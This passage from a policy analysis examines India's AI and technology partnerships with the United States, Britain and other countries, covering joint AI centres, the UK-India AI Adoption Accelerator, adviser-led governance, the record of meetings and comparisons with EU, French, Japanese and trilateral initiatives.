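The two governments were more cautious about a joint Centre for Responsible AI and did not commit to opening one. IIT Madras and the Indian Institute of Science were already working with the universities of Southampton and Oxford on recommendations, which the governments called "building blocks" for a centre. The governments also planned to commission an expert report on areas for collaboration and to send trade missions.

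In October 2025 Starmer and Modi announced an India-UK Joint Centre for AI. The name no longer included "Responsible", though the leaders still used the word to describe the centre's work, which was to cover health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. This programme was more applied than the one the four universities had been preparing. The centre's progress is unclear. The British government did not mention the centre when it announced new AI projects with India in December 2026, and neither did Narayan, by then the minister for AI, in an interview in Delhi the same day.

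### The AI Adoption Accelerator

The projects announced on 3 December 2026 came from the UK-India AI Adoption Accelerator, a competition that pairs British AI companies with Indian customers. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) lists four winners. Exception will try out AI agents with the Indian IT company Infosys, for use in regulated industries such as finance. Vortex IQ will work with HCL, another large IT company, on a tool that finds money a business has earned but failed to collect. Network Science, also with HCL, will connect more than a hundred company systems to several AI models. Disseqt AI will work with CRED, an Indian financial technology company, on ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents.

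Only the Disseqt pilot is mainly about safety. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, so a fault can cause a wrong payment, not just a wrong answer like a chatbot's. Stress-testing means giving the agent awkward or hostile inputs before customers use it, and monitoring means tracking what it does once it is in use. This work could be useful, and CRED is a sensible place to try it, but the pilot covers one company's use of agents and is not a government evaluation of the underlying models.

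The Cabinet Office did not publish a budget, an end date or a measure of success for any of the pilots. On the same day, the two governments and the Indian company Eros Innovation launched a hackathon in which British and Indian students will build "practical, responsible AI tools for industry". Applications open in 2027.

Narayan put more weight on safety in his Delhi interview. According to Webindia123, he called the future of AI security a "really important area", after semiconductors and the adoption of AI, and said that Britain had led the way on it. He also said that Britain wanted the G20 countries to agree technical standards to enforce AI guardrails, and that India and Britain could lead in shaping them. Britain will have an opportunity to pursue this when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. He announced no AI security project with India, saying only that the two countries "can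 do a lot more together".

### Responsible Britain, infrastructural America?

Set out in order of date, the texts show how far the emphasis has shifted.

| Text or project | Responsible AI, safety and security | Infrastructure, adoption and trade |
|---|---|---|
| iCET, 2023–24 | Standards for trustworthy AI; action on bias | Joint research; easier exports of high-performance computing |
| TSI factsheet, July 2024 | Trustworthy AI; compatible governance; work on bias | Trade missions; policy exchange on uses of AI |
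| TRUST, February 2025 | Controls to protect the technology | Roadmap for data centres; access to processors |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, February 2026 | "Secure and trusted" AI, undefined | Pro-innovation regulation; data centres, chips and energy |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection against theft, disruption and hostile control | Working groups on adoption and supply chains |
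| AI Adoption Accelerator, December 2026 | One pilot on testing AI agents | Three pilots of business tools |

In 2023 and 2024, the US and Britain asked India for much the same things on AI, including trustworthy systems and less bias. The Biden administration put these aims in writing with India more than a year before Britain did. The US and British approaches diverged between the TSI factsheet and TRUST, when the US presidency changed.

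Britain then moved some way in the same direction. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, while India was among the 61 countries that signed. The British and American reasons differed. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation at the summit, whereas the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

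Britain has also joined the American agenda on supply chains. It joined Pax Silica two months before India did, and the two countries signed the San Francisco Declaration together. Its newest bilateral project with India, which has "adoption" in its name, is partly meant to find Indian customers for British software companies. None of this is irresponsible, but it does mean that the accelerator announcement and the AI Opportunity Partnership contain similar hopes for growth.

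Most of the apparent safety content in the US-India partnership concerns security in a narrower sense. The TRUST statement and the San Francisco Declaration focus on controlling who can obtain technology and on maintaining supplies. They do not address whether an AI system discriminates, deceives its users or acts outside its instructions. One of the San Francisco working groups covers "security and resilience" and could take up such questions, but the governments have not announced that it will.

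The clearest remaining difference is over international rules. Britain and India agreed in 2024 to work together on AI in the G20 and the United Nations, and Narayan wants common guardrails. But at the Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India has so far been able to agree with both partners because neither has asked it to adopt a specific rule.

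### Joint testing, safety institutes and incident reports

Governments that want to cooperate on the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models, can follow a British and American example. In 2024 the two countries' AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Joint testing lets two teams check each other's methods on the same system. Getting access is the difficult part, because evaluators often need a model before its release and depend on the developer to provide it.

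The TSI factsheet has no such provision for Britain and India. Britain had launched its safety institute eight months before the two governments published the factsheet, at a summit whose results they welcomed. But they named the Alan Turing Institute, a research organisation, to cooperate with Indian centres. The omission may be because India did not announce its own safety institute until January 2025. The accelerator did not add a provision for the safety institutes, and Narayan's remarks on AI security are at most a sign that something may follow.

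The US-India texts contain no such provision either. The AI commitments of iCET came closest, with their common standards and benchmarks, but these do not oblige anyone to open a model to foreign testers. Under TRUST and the AI Opportunity Partnership, the governments promised to cooperate on developing and using AI, but not on evaluating frontier models together. Reports of the San Francisco Declaration mention no joint testing. India's institute may still deal with its British or American counterpart outside these partnerships, through direct contacts or international meetings.

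None of the three partnerships is known to provide for India and its partner to exchange incident reports either. These reports record how an AI system failed or how someone misused it, so that others can prevent a repetition. The *U.S. India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, a February 2026 proposal by two think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project and ORF America, urged American and Indian agencies to develop joint protocols for sharing information on AI-related cyber threats. These protocols would cover attacks, but not necessarily accidents and misbehaviour of AI systems themselves. The AI Opportunity Partnership that the US and Indian governments signed the same month does not include them.

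## The adviser-led model and India's other technology partnerships

The ministries that handle AI, export licences and research funding would do some of this work without iCET, TRUST or the TSI. The case for putting national security advisers above them is that advisers can get decisions from several ministries at once, and faster than the ministries would reach them alone.

### How the model works

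The two advisers agree on which technologies matter most and what they want done before they next meet. Their deputies review progress between meetings. Ministries, regulators and research funders do the work with their own budgets and legal powers. When ministries disagree over something such as a licence or a tax rule, officials can take the dispute to the advisers. The advisers can call the ministries together and, if that fails, go to the head of government.

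Micron's chip plant in Gujarat shows why the adviser-led model could help. An ordinary investor would have had to pursue the subsidy, the tax agreement and the import exemptions separately. Chaudhuri and Bhandari write that India's semiconductor mission, part of MeitY, did the detailed work while the prime minister's office and the national security council monitored it. They call coordination between the Indian and American national security councils crucial.

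The formal arrangements of the three initiatives differ. The Indian and US national security councils ran iCET, with support from India's Ministry of External Affairs and the US State Department. The national security advisers direct the TSI and their deputies review it twice a year, according to IMPRI's *India–UK Technology Security Initiative (TSI)*, an explainer by an Indian think tank that cites the British government. TRUST's arrangements are the least defined, as Trump and Modi did not say in February 2025 who would run it. Chaudhuri and colleagues counted it as adviser-led because they saw it as iCET renamed and restructured.

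### The record of meetings

The table lists the known meetings at which advisers or their deputies dealt with one of the partnerships.

| Partnership | Date | Level | Place | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCET | 31 January 2023 | Advisers | Washington | Launch |
| iCET | December 2023 | Deputies | New Delhi | Interim review |
| iCET | 17 June 2024 | Advisers | New Delhi | Second full review |
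| iCET | 6 January 2025 | Advisers | New Delhi | Last meeting under Biden |
| TRUST | 24 May 2026 | Advisers | New Delhi | TRUST discussed with defence and security |
| TSI | May 2024 | Advisers | New Delhi | Preparation |
| TSI | January 2025 | Deputies | London | First review |
| TSI | 23 April 2026 | Advisers | New Delhi | Progress reviewed at an annual dialogue |

iCET's meetings were fairly regular. When the second adviser-level meeting slipped into 2024, the deputies held a review in the meantime, which also supported the work on export controls, according to the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024). Two weeks before leaving office, Sullivan flew to New Delhi for what the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) called a "capstone" meeting. He saw Modi and the foreign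 minister, S. Jaishankar, as well as Doval.

TRUST has had one recorded meeting of this kind in nearly twenty-two months. Doval and Marco Rubio discussed the initiative in May 2026, according to News On AIR's *NSA Doval, US Secretary of State Rubio discuss defence, security* (2026), which mentions no decisions. Officials may also have raised TRUST on two other occasions, but the reports of them do not mention it. The US deputy national security adviser, Robert Gabriel, was in India on 23 February 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Top US officials in India as nation joins key Pax Silica initiative* (2026) connects the visit with closer ties in general. In August the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, met Doval to discuss "strategic cooperation", according to IANS's *US envoy Gor, NSA Doval discuss deepening strategic cooperation* (2026).

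A US National Security Council team was expected in New Delhi in October 2026, but no report has surfaced that it came. Rubio reached Mumbai on 20 October, and Prokerala's *Discussed energy security and defence cooperation* (2026) names only his wife and Gor as accompanying him. This is weak evidence that the team stayed away, since it could have travelled separately and without publicity.

The TSI started on schedule. India TV's *UK NSA Tim Barrow India visit updates* (2024) reported that Doval and Barrow made it the focus of their talks in May 2024. The deputies held their first review six months after the launch. A twice-yearly schedule implies three more reviews by now, but none has a known date. Chaudhuri and colleagues expected the advisers to review the TSI in the summer of 2025. The first adviser-level review with a public record came the following April, when Doval met Jonathan Powell,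 Barrow's successor. NDTV's *Tech, Terror And Defence* reports that they also discussed terrorism, extremism and defence.

### The case for the advisers

Tarun Chhabra helped design iCET while on the US National Security Council staff. In *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*, Chhabra (2026) told a congressional commission on China that iCET had "one overriding reason". He saw India as the most important swing state in the technology competition with the Chinese Communist Party, because India's choices of suppliers, standards and export rules would shape the wider region.

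If that is the purpose, security officials are a sensible choice to run the partnership. A science ministry would choose projects for their research value, and a licensing office would assess whether a particular export was safe. Unlike either of them, a national security adviser is responsible for judging whether closer ties with India are worth some extra risk, and can put that judgement to the president or prime minister.

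iCET's work on export controls is the best evidence for this argument, particularly the American clearance of the jet engine deal. The TSI is evidence against relying on it too much. It has the same kind of leadership and its own mechanism for licensing problems, yet the governments have announced no licensing result. Chaudhuri and colleagues believed that the arrangement could reduce friction between ministries but that the TSI lacked clear political backing. An adviser's authority comes from the head of government, so it is worth little on a subject in which the head of government takes no interest.

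An adviser with direct access to the prime minister can also help with problems outside technology. In early September 2025, when relations were at a low point, Modi sent Doval to Washington. Doval told Rubio that India wanted to put the acrimony behind it and return to trade talks, according to Indian officials quoted in Bloomberg Government's *India Made Long Push With Trump Behind Scenes to Clinch US Deal* (2026). The two governments announced an interim trade framework the following February. Doval's trip may have helped, and few science ministers could have made it. But it was about trade and the wider relationship. Crises like this will take up much of such an adviser's time, and technology reviews are easy to postpone.

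### Dependence on individuals

Critics can point out that the model relies on a few people who may leave or lose interest. Each of the three countries provides a different test of this criticism.

Events in the United States support the criticism. Sullivan left in January 2025. His successor, Mike Waltz, served until 1 May, when Trump gave the job to Rubio, who also remained secretary of state. Later that month the White House put more than a hundred National Security Council staff on leave, which left fewer people to prepare meetings and follow up with departments. TRUST then went a year without a known adviser-level review.

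The timing fits, but the relationship was also in trouble for other reasons. Hussain and Ganguly (2026) reported in *Rubio aims to rebuild trust between Washington and Delhi*, for the Associated Press, that by May 2026 ties had fallen to their lowest point in over two decades. Even a full staff might not have achieved much while Trump was imposing tariffs on India. The staff cuts came after Waltz cancelled his April trip, so they cannot have caused the first delay. Lalwani (2026) argued in *As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger* that the foundations of the partnership remained sturdy despite the public disputes over trade and immigration. If so, much of the cooperation does not depend on who the adviser is.

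Rubio's two jobs could have helped India. The US national security adviser now also heads the State Department, which administers ITAR and whose decisions India has long wanted to change. Asianet Newsable's *US's Marco Rubio, Ajit Doval discuss defence, tech cooperation* confirms that he still held both posts in May 2026. There is no sign yet that this has produced faster licences, and he has to divide his time between the two jobs.

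Britain's experience is more encouraging. Sunak had chosen General Gwyn Jenkins to succeed Barrow, but Labour scrapped the plan after winning the 2024 election (Markson, 2024, *Starmer appoints Jonathan Powell as national security adviser*). Starmer appointed Powell that November. The governments had therefore launched the TSI with an outgoing British adviser and no settled successor, but the deputies still met in London less than three months after Powell's appointment. The ministries named for each field could continue their projects while the prime minister looked for an adviser, which gave the TSI some protection.

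Powell is also the first special adviser, a political appointee, to hold the post, according to the Institute for Government. This may bring him closer to the prime minister who appointed him but could make a change of prime minister more disruptive. The British government's page *Jonathan Powell* still listed him as national security adviser in August 2026.

India has not changed advisers during these partnerships. Doval has held the post since 2014 and has dealt with every American and British adviser involved. Hindustan Times' *Indian Ocean must connect nations, not divide them* (2026) reports that he was still in the post on 25 November 2026, when he addressed a meeting of Indian Ocean security advisers in Malé. He is 81, and nobody knows how well the Indian side would work under a successor.

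### Reporting and money

How much the public learns depends heavily on what the governments choose to publish. Under Biden, the White House issued long fact sheets after adviser-level meetings. After the May 2026 meeting, India's foreign ministry described the discussion of TRUST in a social media post. The TSI has been somewhat more open because a British minister has had to answer questions about it in Parliament. However, he is a DSIT minister and speaks mainly about what ministries and companies have done.

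Officials can reasonably say that they need privacy to settle licence disputes or discuss a company's confidential plans, but that does not explain why they could not publish the date of a review, the AI roadmap due in 2025 or a list of promises with their current status. Without such a list, outsiders cannot easily tell a delayed project from an abandoned one.

Advisers also lack a budget, so they can ask a ministry to pay for something but cannot offer money in return. Chaudhuri and Bhandari heard people involved with iCET speak of "iCET fatigue", and reported doubts about whether the two sides had the capacity to meet such a broad set of goals. For the TSI, participants at the meeting Chaudhuri and colleagues organised wanted long-term funding and a shared approach to risk.

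Research councils already pay for joint projects, including under the TSI, as defenders of the adviser-led model can point out. A joint chip line, though, would need several years of funding from both countries and might not fit any existing programme. The advisers could help by persuading finance ministries to commit the money, but neither partnership yet offers an example of this for a jointly funded project of that size.

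### Are diplomats taking over TRUST?

Since February 2026, officials other than the national security advisers have handled much of the US-India work on AI. Krishnan of MeitY signed the AI Opportunity Partnership on India's behalf, and State Department officials signed it for the United States. In June, Krishnan met Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, to discuss chips, AI and critical minerals, according to IANS's *India-US Tech Cooperation* (2026).

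India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, discussed TRUST with Allison Hooker, the US under secretary of state for political affairs, in New York in September. They also discussed energy, sanctions and civil nuclear cooperation, according to IANS's *India, US discuss energy security, SRIA and civil nuclear cooperation* (2026). Misri discussed Pax Silica separately with Helberg. The diplomats thus treated TRUST as part of the general relationship, while Helberg dealt with semiconductors and supply chains, which had been central to iCET.

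Trade officials also handle some technology issues. Chhabra noted in his testimony that the February trade framework included a commitment to increase trade in technology products, including AI chips for data centres. In November an American trade team had AI, data security and intellectual property on its agenda. An Indian commerce ministry official said these talks were not part of the formal trade negotiations, according to Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026).

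None of this proves that the advisers have lost control. Ministries always handled signing and implementation under this model, and the two foreign ministries supported iCET from the start. Rubio, the American adviser, also heads the State Department, so Hooker and Helberg work for him. Helberg presented TRUST and Pax Silica as compatible. In June he cited TRUST as an existing area of collaboration and said Pax Silica "opens the door" to more work on chips and minerals, as quoted in Prokerala's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026).

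The division of labour has nevertheless changed since iCET, when the security councils prepared the main technology texts and their advisers met to review them. In 2026 the State Department has provided the new AI texts and held most of the visible meetings. Helberg arrived in New Delhi on 6 December, during a push to complete the trade deal, according to IANS's *Top US economic diplomat Helberg in New Delhi* (2026). TRUST now looks adviser-led mainly on paper, although advisers may still settle the hardest disputes in private.

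### Partnerships run by ministers and leaders

India has technology partnerships in which security advisers are not in charge. The four in the table cover some of the same ground.

| Partnership | Who leads it | What it says about AI | A dated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-India Trade and Technology Council | Indian ministers and European commissioners | Work on trustworthy AI and large language models | Research calls worth about €41 million, May 2025 |
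| India-France AI roadmap | The French president and Indian prime minister | Safe, open, secure and trustworthy AI | Indian start-ups in the Paris incubator Station F, by February 2025 |
| Japan-India AI Cooperation Initiative | The two prime ministers, with digital ministries carrying out much of the work | Language models, training and help for start-ups | A renewed digital partnership, August 2025 |
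| Australia-Canada-India Technology and Innovation Partnership | The three prime ministers, with officials to follow up | Development and mass adoption of AI | A launch statement, November 2025 |

The Trade and Technology Council is the closest comparison. Modi and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed to set it up in 2022, and its ministers met in May 2023 and February 2025, which is no faster than the advisers' timetable under iCET. Its two research calls, on marine pollution and on making hydrogen from waste, were worth roughly as much as all the TSI's published funding outside AI. The commissioners and ministers could draw the money from research programmes without a security adviser's help.

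The council also created a link on AI that the American and British partnerships lack. At the 2025 meeting, the two sides agreed to deepen cooperation between the European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, India's public AI programme. The AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under EU law, so India gained a direct connection with a regulator of frontier AI. The agreement covers research questions and tools for responsible AI but does not provide for joint testing of models.

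The council is at a disadvantage on export controls because member states, not the Commission, issue export licences. A French or German company still has to apply to its own government. An adviser in Washington or London at least works in the same government as the licensing officials. This is a practical reason to use advisers for jet engines or restricted chips, but it has little bearing on who should run a research competition or train AI engineers.

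The French partnership shows that leaders who care about a subject can also work on it without an adviser-led structure. President Emmanuel Macron and Modi co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and India hosted the next one a year later. Their roadmap uses much the same language about trustworthy AI as the TSI. The start-up scheme is a small but concrete result that gives young Indian companies a base in Paris.

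The prime ministers of India and Japan launched the AI initiative in August 2025 and left much of the follow-up to ministries. The two countries also signed a renewed digital partnership at the summit, covering digital talent and joint research in AI and semiconductors. Like many items in the iCET and TSI fact sheets, the partnership is so far an agreement to cooperate rather than a completed project.

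The partnership with Australia and Canada is the newest and loosest of the four. The three leaders announced it on the sidelines of the G20 summit in Johannesburg, emphasized clean energy and critical minerals, and asked officials to meet in early 2026. Projects may move slowly because all three governments have to agree on each one, but Australia and Canada can offer minerals that India needs. The leaders' statement on AI covers adoption and does not set out common rules or tests.

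In May 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that India had only two technology partnerships anchored by its national security adviser, and none of these partnerships adds to that count. IMPRI repeats the figure but takes it from them, so it is not independent confirmation. A different definition could change the total. For example, US National Security Council staff helped lead a technology dialogue with India and South Korea in March 2024, which Chaudhuri and Bhandari treat as part of iCET. Doval also holds a regular strategic dialogue with the French president's diplomatic adviser, but discussing technology there does not put the two men in charge of the AI roadmap.
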